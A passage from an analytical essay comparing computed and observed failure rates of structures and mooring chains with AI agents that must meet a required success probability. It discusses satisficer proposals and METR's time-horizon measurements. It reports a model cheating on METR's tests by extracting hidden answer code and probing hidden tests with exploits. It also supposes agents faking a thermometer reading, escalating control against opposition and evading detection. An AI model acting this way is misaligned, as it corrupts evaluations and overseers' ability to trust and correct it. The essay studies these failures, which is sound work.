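Their result with earthquakes and floods is less certain. They estimate that including these events raises the collapse frequency by a factor of 3 to 20, to between 10 and 700 per million. The median of all the calculations is 600 per million, so the ratio of computed to observed frequency runs from just below 1 to 60. But the upper figure of 700 appears to be ten times too high, because the frequency without these events is 3.3 per million, and twenty times that is 66. With 66, the ratio runs from about 9 to 60, and the calculations look more conservative than the paper claims.

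Proske and Schmid acknowledge that the 21 publications are a weak sample. At least four concern tall structures, while most buildings are low. The sample also mixes codes, building ages and definitions of failure. The three studies of human error give values from 6.4 to 86,300 per million per year, so the computed probabilities aren't purely nominal either.

Collapse rates vary widely between countries, and Proske and Schmid find the high rates in various developing countries worrying. Others often blame these rates on human error and lack of training. If they are right, a safety concept that leaves out human error is of limited use in those countries. Because rates vary so widely, buildings in some countries can fail more often than computed even if the worldwide ratio of computed to observed failure probability is above 1.

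### Bridges, dams and other structures

*Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) extends the comparison to eight kinds of structure. The rates in the table are medians per 100,000 structures per year.

| Structure | Computed failures | Observed collapses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges | 20.0 | 11.7 | 1.71 |
| Dams | 34.6 | 30.2 | 1.15 |
| Tunnels | 53.0 | 21.5 | 2.47 |
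| Retaining walls | 135 | 81.4 | 1.66 |
| Buildings | 1.06 | 0.33 | 3.21 |
| Stadiums | 28.0 | 3.3 | 8.5 |
| Wind turbines | 12.3 | 9.4 | 1.31 |
| Nuclear power plants | 2.04 | 2.31 | 0.88 |

Proske estimates that computed failure probabilities are typically about twice the observed ones, and attributes the difference to quality assurance and conservative assumptions. He calls this margin implicit safety, while Teichgräber and colleagues call it hidden safety. For stadiums, he prints a ratio of 2.50, but the ratio of his two medians is 8.5.

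Proske estimates that the world has 2 billion buildings, so a rate of 3.3 collapses per million means about 6,600 a year. Chance has little effect on a total that large, but missing records could have a large effect. If the surveys missed more than two-thirds of collapses, the ratio for buildings would fall below 1.

For nuclear plants, chance is the larger problem. Proske lists 600 plants and says the technology is 70 years old, so the plants have run for at most 42,000 plant-years. At the observed rate, even that many would produce only about one failure, which is too few to tell whether the true ratio is 0.88 or 3.

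Proske and the literature on error also disagree about what causes collapses. He attributes the vast majority to large natural events, mainly floods for bridges and earthquakes for buildings, and gives poor design and poor quality control a minor role in industrialized countries today. The floods of July 2021 brought down at least 62 bridges in Germany. Part of this disagreement may again be about labels, since one database may record a flood and another a design error when a river washes out a shallow foundation.

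The stock also contains structures from many periods. Proske estimates that the collapse frequency of bridges falls by a factor of 4.7 per century. He reports that only about 15% of Swiss structures date from after 2003, when earthquake design became sufficient by today's standards. A calculation for a new building therefore describes a different group of buildings from a collapse count, which covers mostly old ones.

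### The moorings of drilling units

Mooring lines, typically eight, hold a semi-submersible drilling unit in place as it floats above the well. DNV GL, a company that sets technical standards for ships and offshore units, calibrated its mooring standard E301 to a target of one line failure in 10,000 operating years and one loss of several lines at once in 100,000 years. In *North Sea mooring systems*, Will Brindley and Andrew Comley compared these targets with the failures recorded in UK waters from 1996 to 2005. In heavy weather, a unit lost a line about once every 24 years and several lines about once every 112 years.

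Brindley and Comley report an average of 34 units in *Monitoring mooring reliability*, which makes 340 unit-years. Over that period there were about 14 line failures and three events in which several lines broke. The rate of line failures was more than 400 times its target, and the rate of multiple-line events was about 900 times its target.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. At the target rate, the probability of even one line failure in 340 unit-years would be about 3%. The 14 observed failures give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one failure per 44 unit-years to one per 14. Even if the target applied to each of the eight lines separately, the observed failure rate would still be about fifty times the allowed rate.

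The record probably undercounts failures, because Brindley and Comley left out those in calm weather and during anchor handling, and they note that operators don't report every broken line. Official accident records have similar gaps. A 1999 check of four databases found that none listed all flooding incidents on floating offshore units, and that some incidents were in none of the four. The UK safety regulator, HSE, therefore combined several sources for its *Accident statistics for floating offshore units on the UK Continental Shelf 1980-2005*.

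Other work supports the finding. Longridge, Kwan and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Reliability of MODU Mooring Systems through Better Design Standards and Practices*, put the failure probability of such moorings on the order of 1 in 100. Lone, Sauder and colleagues (2022), in *Fatigue reliability of mooring chains, including mean load and corrosion effects*, report that mooring lines have failed much more often than the targets of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year.

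### Why stronger chains may not close the gap

Brindley and Comley suggest two explanations. Lines may be too weak because of defects that the calibration leaves out, such as gross manufacturing faults and design errors, or they may fail through other mechanisms, such as fatigue. If the calculation were right about ordinary overload, these other causes would have to account for more than 99% of line failures. But the calculation may be wrong. Brindley and Comley also name overload as a critical factor and call for better models of extreme wave forces.

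Comparing Norwegian and British waters partly tests the computed probabilities, because Norwegian rules require stronger moorings. If most lines broke through simple overload, Norway should have a much lower failure rate. Stanisic and colleagues calculated that raising the safety factor of a North Sea mooring from 1.5 to 1.67 cut its failure probability to a fifth. Yet from 1996 to 2013, the reported failure rates in Norway and Britain were similar. Brindley and Comley conclude that strength is a poor indicator of reliability, but they caution that different reporting habits may have biased the comparison.

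Measures to add strength can also create new risks of failure. On a typical unit in the harshest North Sea locations, the stricter rules would require chain 87 mm thick instead of 76 mm, with about 31% more steel in the cross-section. Thicker chain is harder to heat-treat and weld consistently. Stronger grades of steel tolerate cracks less well, and fiber rope is easily damaged from outside. An operator might choose a larger vessel with powerful thrusters, but larger vessels have experienced higher loads than the usual analysis predicts, and badly tuned thrusters can increase the load on the lines.

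Later failures confirmed the concern about stronger steel. *Usability and suitability of high strength mooring chains* (Barros, Østby and colleagues, 2022) investigated breaks in a high-strength grade called R5 for Havtil, the Norwegian petroleum safety regulator. Some chains had broken at tensions far below their rated strength. Havtil's summary, published under the same title, counts 18 incidents, mostly in Norwegian waters, and names hydrogen embrittlement as the most probable mechanism. Dragging a chain over rough surfaces creates a hard layer in which cracks start easily. The electric current that protects the steel from corrosion produces hydrogen at its surface, which helps the cracks grow.

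Barros and colleagues point out that operating practices and rules changed when R5 came into use, so R5 chains also had to withstand higher loads and stronger protective currents. The older grade was therefore not necessarily safer in itself.

DNV, the successor to DNV GL, has since changed its rules. In 2021 it issued a new edition of E301, *Position mooring*, and separate guidance on managing mooring integrity over a mooring's whole life. Barros and colleagues list further changes from 2022. Crews must electrically isolate the chain from the anchor-handling vessel, limit the tension while chain runs over the vessel's stern roller, and inspect chain after very high loads. The standard for chain steel now also caps the ratio of yield strength to tensile strength, because some batches were strong but not tough. None of the listed changes raises the general safety factor against storm tension.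 The Norwegian record cited by Brindley and Comley ends in 2013, so it can't show whether these changes have worked.

### How both findings can hold

Human error can cause most failures even if structures fail less often than computed. Suppose 80% of the world's 3.3 building collapses per million come from causes that calculations leave out, such as human error. Ordinary variation in loads and materials then causes the remaining 0.66 per million, while the median calculation gives 10.6. The calculations would therefore overestimate the probability of failure from ordinary variation by a factor of 16. If the omitted causes accounted for 60% or 90% of collapses, the factor would be 8 or 32, respectively.

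A small reserve of strength could produce such a factor. The steel rod from the earlier sections is 16 times less likely to fail if it has 13% more strength than its target requires, and many beams in the surveyed British buildings had far more unused capacity than that. But the error shares and the collapse counts come from different sets of structures, so this arithmetic shows only that the two findings are compatible.

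Design standards for mooring chain can underestimate one influence on a chain's life and overlook much of another. Lone and colleagues fitted a model to fatigue tests on 125 samples of full-size chain, 77 of them from chains that had been in service. In their model, reducing the average tension from 20% to 10% of breaking strength makes a chain last about three times as long, while going from the mildest corrosion grade to the worst cuts its life by about 77%. The standards are based on tests of new chain at 20%, ignore the actual average tension and make only a simple allowance for corrosion. They therefore underestimate the life of a lightly loaded chain and can overestimate the life of a badly corroded one. A chain that is both lightly loaded and badly corroded would last about 74% as long as new chain at 20%. The two errors largely cancel in that case, so someone who checked only the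 chain's total life would find the standards' assumption roughly right and miss both errors.

Computed and observed failures are also different events. In a typical calculation, failure means that the load exceeds the resistance at one place in one member. The building may survive this with repairable damage, so computed failures are more frequent than collapses. Treating members separately has the opposite effect, as with the roof that hangs from ten rods. In an example by Lone and colleagues, a chain of 1,000 links that fail independently is nearly 1,000 times as likely to fail as a single link.

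For a drilling unit, one broken line usually means lost drilling time and the cost of reconnection, but losing several can be a disaster. The production vessel Gryphon Alpha lost four of its ten lines in a North Sea storm in 2011, and returning it to service cost an estimated $1.8 billion, according to Offshore Engineer's *Mooring line failures attract industry attention*. The industry disagrees about which of these events should count as a mooring failure. The drilling units missed their target on either definition, so this disagreement can't explain the gap.

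Inspection also lowers the number of failures without changing the design-stage calculation. Terwel and colleagues cite an estimate of 20,000 building mistakes a year in the Netherlands, while the newspaper database averages about 24 incidents a year. Even if the newspaper missed most incidents, checking or spare strength must have kept nearly all the mistakes from causing one. Moorings get some of this protection too. Offshore Engineer reports that operators had repaired or replaced 150 lines on 33 floating production systems. But fatigue cracks under water are hard to find, and crews repeatedly lift, drag and reset the chains of a mobile unit, while a building's columns stay in place.

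### How many structure-years a test needs

A structure-year is one structure standing for one year. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 per year, investigators need about 300,000 structure-years without a failure. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, they would expect three failures over that many structure-years and have a 5% chance of seeing none.

Detecting a difference between two rates takes longer. Suppose the computed annual failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the true rate is twice that. Investigators would need about 900,000 structure-years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5% level. They would expect nine failures at the computed rate and eighteen at the true one. A country with 100,000 similar buildings would accumulate this much data in nine years if it recorded every collapse.

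A much smaller record can refute a claim. The drilling units' 340 unit-years were enough because the failure rate was hundreds of times the target. The same fleet could hardly have confirmed the target, because 34 units would have to operate for about 880 years without a line failure to show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000.

Many computed probabilities therefore cannot be tested using a single type of structure. Pooling types gives more structure-years, but if one type is safer than computed and another is less safe, the errors can cancel and make the average look right even though both calculations are wrong.

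### Records that would settle the question

A useful register would cover every structure of one type in one country, including those that never failed, and record each one's age, design code, inspections and repairs. Engineers would compute failure probabilities for a random sample before anyone knew which structures would fail, so the comparison with observed failures would not depend on which cases researchers chose to publish.

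The register would need separate entries for exceeded limit states, partial collapses and total collapses. HSE's *Accident statistics for offshore units on the UK Continental Shelf 1990-2007* similarly reports accidents separately from the events within them. The register would also need to separate failures whose causes were modeled from those whose causes were omitted. Investigators could then compare the computed probability with the rate of modeled failures alone, and use the rate of all failures to judge how safe the structures are.

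Two independent lists of collapses would help estimate how many are missing from both. If one list had 40 collapses, the other had 30, and 12 appeared on both, the estimated total would be 40 × 30 / 12, or 100. The estimate would be too low if the same small collapses tended to be missing from both lists.

The cause of mooring line failures is easier to establish than their rate. Operators could record the tension in every line and keep the broken link after each failure. A sound chain that broke above its design tension would suggest an error in the load model, and one that broke well below its rated strength would suggest damage, fatigue or a defect. If half of all line failures were true overloads, the chance of finding two or fewer among 14 would be less than 1%. A record as short as the British one could therefore have shown whether stronger chain was the right remedy.

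## What carries over to agents with a required success probability

Engineers can rarely test a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 per year, but a success rate of 95% is easy to test. An agent that succeeds at most 95% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 59 independent trials without a failure. Agents that are allowed to fail one time in twenty therefore avoid one of the main difficulties with computed failure probabilities. Other difficulties remain, and some get worse because an agent can compare far more plans than an engineer and can interfere with the test of its own success.

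### Proposals for agents that do just enough

The SatisfIA project, which Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that do not maximize an objective function. Its call for volunteers, *SatisfIA*, gives the example of an AI butler that has to make 100 to 150 ml of tea at 70 to 80°C. The butler may take at most ten minutes and spend at most $1, and must succeed with probability at least 95%.

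The SatisfIA project states goals as acceptable ranges, which it calls aspirations. For example, an agent that manages the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. Its main reason for using ranges is that nobody knows how to write an objective function that is safe to maximize. A powerful agent could exploit any difference between the function and what people want. The project connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

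An aspiration is usually easier to meet than a maximum, so several plans will often qualify, and the agent can choose among them based on safety. The safety criteria the project has considered include how much a plan changes the agent's surroundings and how unusual the behavior is. The agent then picks at random from the plans that look safe.

The butler has limits on time and money but doesn't minimize either, so it is not quite a success-constrained agent. The call for volunteers contrasts the butler with an agent that makes tea as fast and as cheaply as possible.

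*Defining a limited satisficer* comes closer to the RBDO problem. A satisficer is an agent that looks for a good enough result instead of the best one. The post starts from the intuitive picture of an agent that reaches its goal with the least effort, disturbs the world no more than necessary, and leaves the goal unmet if reaching it would do too much damage. It lists properties such an agent should have. For instance, it should not have large effects for small gains, and it should not effectively resist an agent with the opposite goal. A reader's comment below the post turned the idea into a formula:

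minimize n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀

Here x is a plan, u(x) is how good its result is, u₀ is the threshold for good enough, and n(x) measures effort and harm to others. To darken a room, such an agent would adjust the curtains well before considering a satellite to block the sun. If u is 1 when the agent reaches its goal and 0 otherwise, the expected value of u is the probability of success. Requiring that value to be at least 0.95 gives a problem of the same form as the steel rod problem.

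None of these proposals refers to structural reliability, and no published work seems to compare the two. Applying the engineering record to agents is therefore an inference from the shared mathematics.

### Objections to minimizing cost

Another commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* objected that such an agent is still an optimizer with a different stopping condition, so it may have the faults of other optimizers. In the formula above, the agent stops trying to improve the result at u₀ but keeps trying to lower the cost. If cost means net spending, it has no lower limit, and an agent that makes the tea and then sells the kettle does better than one that only makes the tea. If cost means gross spending, it can't fall below zero, but the agent still prefers a plan that saves a tenth of a cent, whatever else that plan does.

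The same commenter pointed out that the proposal assumes disturbing the world takes effort. When a harmful plan takes no more effort than a harmless one, minimizing effort gives the agent no reason to avoid it. The post's author agreed and wanted to penalize such harm directly, which requires someone to define the harm.

A different problem arises when someone opposes the agent, for example by repeatedly switching off the kettle. Plans that use few resources no longer reach a 95% chance of success, so the agent moves on to plans that use more, such as locking the kitchen door. A commenter pointed out that satisficers with a fixed threshold would use everything they have against an opponent. The butler's limits of $1 and ten minutes prevent this escalation if they cover everything the agent does, because it soon runs out of permitted plans.

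*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* proposes charging an agent for its own computation, so that it stops searching earlier. The post compares the agent to a player at a machine that sells tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. The player may buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the highest. If the best ticket so far is x, one more ticket raises the payoff on average by

(1 − x)² / 2

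The player should stop on reaching 0.8 if each ticket costs 0.02, and on reaching 0.9 if each costs 0.005. The player still maximizes the total payoff, but the ticket price makes it sensible to accept a good enough ticket.

An agent could avoid the charge by delegating computation to a machine that the measure doesn't cover. The post argues that the charge partly protects against this, because an agent that searches less is less likely to find the trick. But the protection has to work every time. If the agent had a 1% chance of finding the trick at each step, it would have a 63% chance of finding it within 100 steps, and nothing would then limit its search. According to the post, a simple version of the idea probably won't work.

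Capping cost at a fixed level is therefore safer than minimizing it, at least against opposition and endless trimming, but neither protects against harm that doesn't add to that cost.

### A cup of tea at 95%

Suppose an agent has the butler's task but always chooses the plan that uses the fewest resources among those with an estimated success probability of at least 95%. It gets the volume and the time right, so only the temperature is uncertain. The tea's temperature is normally distributed around the agent's target, with a standard deviation of 1.5°C.

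If the agent aims for 75°C, the middle of the range, its success probability is 99.9%. But heating water takes electricity, so it aims lower. A normal variable has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, and the cheapest acceptable aim is therefore

70 + 1.645 × 1.5 = 72.5°C

The agent now misses the range with 1 cup in 20 instead of about 1 in 1,200. For 125 ml of water that starts at 20°C, the change saves about 5% of the energy, which is worth less than a hundredth of a cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Almost anyone would pay that much for reliable tea, but the agent places no value on a success probability above 95%.

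As with the rod, the constraint can be inactive for practical reasons. If the kettle only has settings at 70, 75 and 80°C, the agent has to choose 75°C and succeeds 99.9% of the time. Replacing this kettle with a finely adjustable one would make the agent less reliable.

An agent that doesn't minimize cost can end up well above the required success probability. If it picked its target temperature at random from the acceptable range of 72.5 to 77.5°C, as a SatisfIA agent might, it would succeed 98.8% of the time on average. Like most of the unused steel in British beams, the extra reliability would be something nobody had asked for. It could easily be lost if the designers added a safety criterion that favored cooler water to prevent scalding. An agent that always took the safest plan would then aim for 72.5°C again.

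### Choosing among many plans

The selection error that makes the cheapest of ten roof layouts less safe than intended also affects the tea. Suppose the agent can choose between ten ways of heating water, all of which would cost the same for tea of the same temperature. Its estimates of how hot each method gets the tea have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.45°C. The agent heats the tea least with the method whose temperature it overestimates most, so that method is the cheapest. The overestimate for that method is 0.7°C on average, so the tea averages 71.8°C instead of 72.5°C, and the success probability is 88% instead of 95%.

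The table gives the success probability at the expected error for different numbers of methods. The last column is for an agent that must reach an estimated 99%.

| Methods compared | Required 95% | Required 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 88% | 97% |
| 100 | 81% | 94% |
| 1,000,000 | 57% | 81% |

A computer can compare a million plans, far more than the number of layouts an engineering office would compare by hand. The last row is too pessimistic for most real tasks because shared errors and real differences in cost would weaken the effect, as with roof layouts. Still, an agent that compares more plans can end up less reliable, even if its world model stays the same and is right on average.

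The remedy is again to collect new data on the chosen plan, which the agent could do by making a few trial cups. Rerunning the same world model would give the same wrong answer.

### Precautions that the agent drops

Whether the agent takes a precaution depends on whether its cost measure and success criterion include that precaution. For example, cost might mean the agent's own time and electricity, and success might mean tea of the right volume and temperature within ten minutes.

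| | Helps the agent meet its success criterion | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Adds to measured cost | Checking the thermometer: only as often as 95% requires | Wiping up spilled water: dropped |
| Adds nothing to measured cost | Asking a person to watch the kettle: used freely | Taking a clean cup when a dirty one is equally close: left to chance |

A person might slip on the wet floor, but that risk doesn't change the agent's computed success probability. This is like a failure mode missing from a structural model, except that the agent has a reason to make the failure more likely, since wiping the floor takes time. A less obvious problem is that the agent may use a lot of the time of the person watching the kettle, because the cost measure leaves out other people's time.

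Adding a dry floor to the success criterion would only partly help. The agent would have to get both the tea and the floor right 95% of the time, and it would divide the permitted 5% of failures between them in whichever way took the least effort. If wiping takes more effort than heating, most of the failures will be wet floors. Optimized structures behave similarly when one limit covers several failure modes.

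Designers could instead set a separate limit for each harmful outcome, as in RBDO. For example, they might require the probability of leaving the stove on to be at most 1 in 100,000 per cup. But the agent would reduce its precautions until it only just met that limit too, and checking the limit would take about 300,000 cups without such a failure, the same as the number of structure-years needed for structures. One robot that makes 20 cups a day would need 41 years, while a thousand robots would need 15 days. Testing many identical robots is easier than waiting for storms, but it can't reveal hazards that are absent from the test kitchens.

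### Asking for 99% to obtain 95%

A designer who needs a 95% success probability could add a margin by requiring an estimated 99%. The agent would then aim for 73.5°C, and the success probability would still reach 95% if the agent overestimated the tea's temperature by up to 1°C. The table of heating methods shows that this margin also covers the selection error from choosing among ten methods and nearly covers it for a hundred.

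The margin can cover some failures that the world model leaves out. If a power cut stops the kettle 3% of the time and the model contains no power cuts, an agent that aims for 95% succeeds 92% of the time, and one that aims for 99% succeeds 96% of the time. The margin is enough if the total probability of omitted failures of this kind is at most about 4%.

A stricter success requirement doesn't bring back a precaution that the success criterion ignores, so the floor stays wet even when the required success probability is 99%. It also doesn't help if the agent measures success wrongly. If the thermometer always reads 10°C too high, the agent will serve tea at about 63°C and expect to succeed 99% of the time.

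Raising the required success probability can make an agent more dangerous. A stronger rod is usually safer, but an agent that must be more certain of success needs more control over its surroundings. One cup can't reach 99.99% here, because even aiming for 75°C gives only 99.9%. The agent would have to make a second cup or find a better thermometer. To guard against power cuts and people who switch off the kettle, it might take control of things that have little to do with tea. The success margin therefore works against limiting the agent's effort.

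A margin also greatly reduces what agents can do on tasks they find difficult. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this with time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert would need, so it measures difficulty, not how long the model works. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%.

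METR fits a logistic curve, which has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = k × ln(h / t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k is the steepness of the curve. For horizons of 16 and 3 hours, k is about 0.83. Extending the curve gives a horizon of about 27 minutes at 95% success and 4 minutes at 99%. A designer who required 99% to be sure of 95% would therefore have to give the agent tasks about seven times shorter.

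METR has not published these two values, and the extrapolation is rough. Because 16 hours is only a lower bound, both horizons may be shorter. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and the results would be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If one test task in a hundred can't be solved, even a perfect agent will score only 99%.

The shape of the curve is also doubtful for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly elsewhere. An agent that succeeds at 95% of half-hour tasks might therefore fall short of 99% success even on two-minute tasks.

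### An agent that judges its own success

In structural engineering, a committee writes the code, an engineer designs the beam, and often another engineer checks the calculation. A success-constrained agent may do all three jobs, since it chooses the plan and estimates whether it meets the requirement. An agent that overestimates its chance of success will stop working too early, and it won't be able to detect the error from its own calculation.

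An average success rate from earlier tasks doesn't solve this problem. METR describes a GPT-5 agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent could tell which kind of task it had, it could safely accept the ones it always completes. An agent that knew only its average would estimate about a 50% chance of success on every task and reject them all under a 95% requirement.

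The same figures show that repetition has limits. Two independent attempts with an 80% chance each would give a 96% chance of at least one success, though the agent would have to recognize which attempt had worked to benefit from it. But trying again doesn't help with a task at which the agent always fails. Two attempts by the same model can fail for the same reason, like two rods from the same weak batch of steel.

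Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's own figures for coding agents in its research department. Without help, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring the training of models and 25% for writing code for the systems that run them. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. An agent that used its success rate for monitoring to predict its success at writing this code would overestimate it about threefold. All of these rates are well below 95%.

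Benchmarks may overstate what agents can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that in real research, agents can handle only much shorter tasks than benchmark horizons suggest. One reason is that benchmarks favor tasks a computer can score. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it.

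*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports that METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were still weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its employees considered none of the results useful. A success-constrained agent needs a clear definition of success, so it is better suited to making tea than to work whose quality experts have to judge.

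None of these measurements shows how well agents estimate their own chances of success. To find out, testers would have to record the agent's stated probability before each task and compare it with the result. If an agent rated 1,000 plans at 95% or more and only 880 worked, it would be overconfident. Testers should include only plans the agent chose to carry out, because selection makes these less reliable than the plans it only considered.

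### Changing the test

A steel rod can't reduce the load it carries or change the definition of failure, but an agent may be able to do both. The tea agent could persuade the person to accept cooler tea, or it could warm the thermometer with a lamp. If faking the reading takes less electricity than heating the tea, minimizing electricity use favors faking it.

Cheating has already made some measurements of AI models nearly useless. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other cases, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden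 tests.

The estimated 50% time horizon depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these three estimates a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three describe the same model on the same tasks. A structural engineer would have a similar problem if nobody could agree where g equals zero.

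Forbidding cheating isn't enough if the agent only has to succeed with a probability of 95%. Suppose cheating takes almost no resources, testers catch it one time in twenty, and an attempt counts as a failure if they do. Cheating then succeeds 95% of the time, which meets the requirement, so the agent would choose it over any honest plan that takes more resources. A 99% requirement would rule out this trick, but not one that testers catch only once in 200 attempts.

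A clean record can also be harder to interpret for an agent than for a bridge, where fifty years without damage is at least weak evidence of safety. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior, and wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehavior. Such models might be better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection, and counting failures alone isn't enough to tell which.

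Another reason for independent checks is that an agent may be able to influence its test. Outside checks of AI models grew in 2026, but they still depended on the companies. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

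Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed the most important evidence from their published report. A building designer normally can't decide which calculations the checking engineer may discuss. A safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, would give outside evaluators something like a designer's calculations to review. It would still need a reviewer the developer can't overrule.

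### No stock of accepted agents

Code committees can calibrate to beams and walls that people have used for decades, but agents have no comparable record. Newsroom America reports that, on METR's original chart, the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubled every four months, a pace that would make it eight times as long after a year. A year's experience with one model would be weak evidence about its successor, which could take on longer tasks and fail in new ways.

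Designers could instead base the required success probability on human performance. If human butlers serve tea at the right temperature 97% of the time and nobody complains, 97% is a reasonable requirement for an agent. This could work for ordinary success, but it doesn't ensure that the agent's failures would resemble a human's. A human butler who fails usually serves lukewarm tea and is unlikely to warm the thermometer with a lamp, as an agent might.

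Human performance is also hard to measure. METR usually takes the average time of the people who completed a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the models' horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Comparisons between models are therefore more trustworthy than any one model's horizon in hours.

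An agent's reliability can change when its world model changes, even if its required success probability stays the same. Suppose an older tea agent assumed a standard deviation of 2°C when the true value was 1.5°C. It would aim for 73.3°C and succeed 98.6% of the time, and its users would get used to that. An update that corrected the world model would lower the aim to 72.5°C and the success rate to 95%. The agent would then fail more than three times as often, which is the same loss of hidden safety that engineers found with better wind models. To prevent this, the developer would have to raise the requirement to 98.6% at the same time.

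### Failing safely

When a structure fails, it can injure people. An agent asked to make tea can fail harmlessly by giving up, and it can also do harm while succeeding, for example by stealing a neighbor's kettle. A required success probability depends only on whether the tea gets made, so giving up counts as a failure and making tea with the stolen kettle counts as a success.

The formula for a success-constrained agent also doesn't cover the case where no plan reaches 95%. An engineer who finds no acceptable design doesn't build the structure. An agent's designers have to decide in advance whether it stops, asks a person or lowers its standard. The satisficer in *Defining a limited satisficer* would accept leaving its goal unmet, but the commenter's formula doesn't include that rule. If the agent chose the plan with the highest success probability whenever none reached 95%, it would become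 a maximizer on the hardest tasks.

Stopping is safe only if the agent can stop at any point without leaving a hazard behind. If the tea agent reaches its ten-minute limit with a pan on a lit stove, it should turn off the stove before it quits. Turning off the stove takes time, and the success criterion doesn't require it. The designers could reserve the last minute for shutting down, with a separate budget and test, so that the agent can't save money on it. The agent would then make fewer cups of tea, because a plan that needs all ten minutes would no longer qualify.
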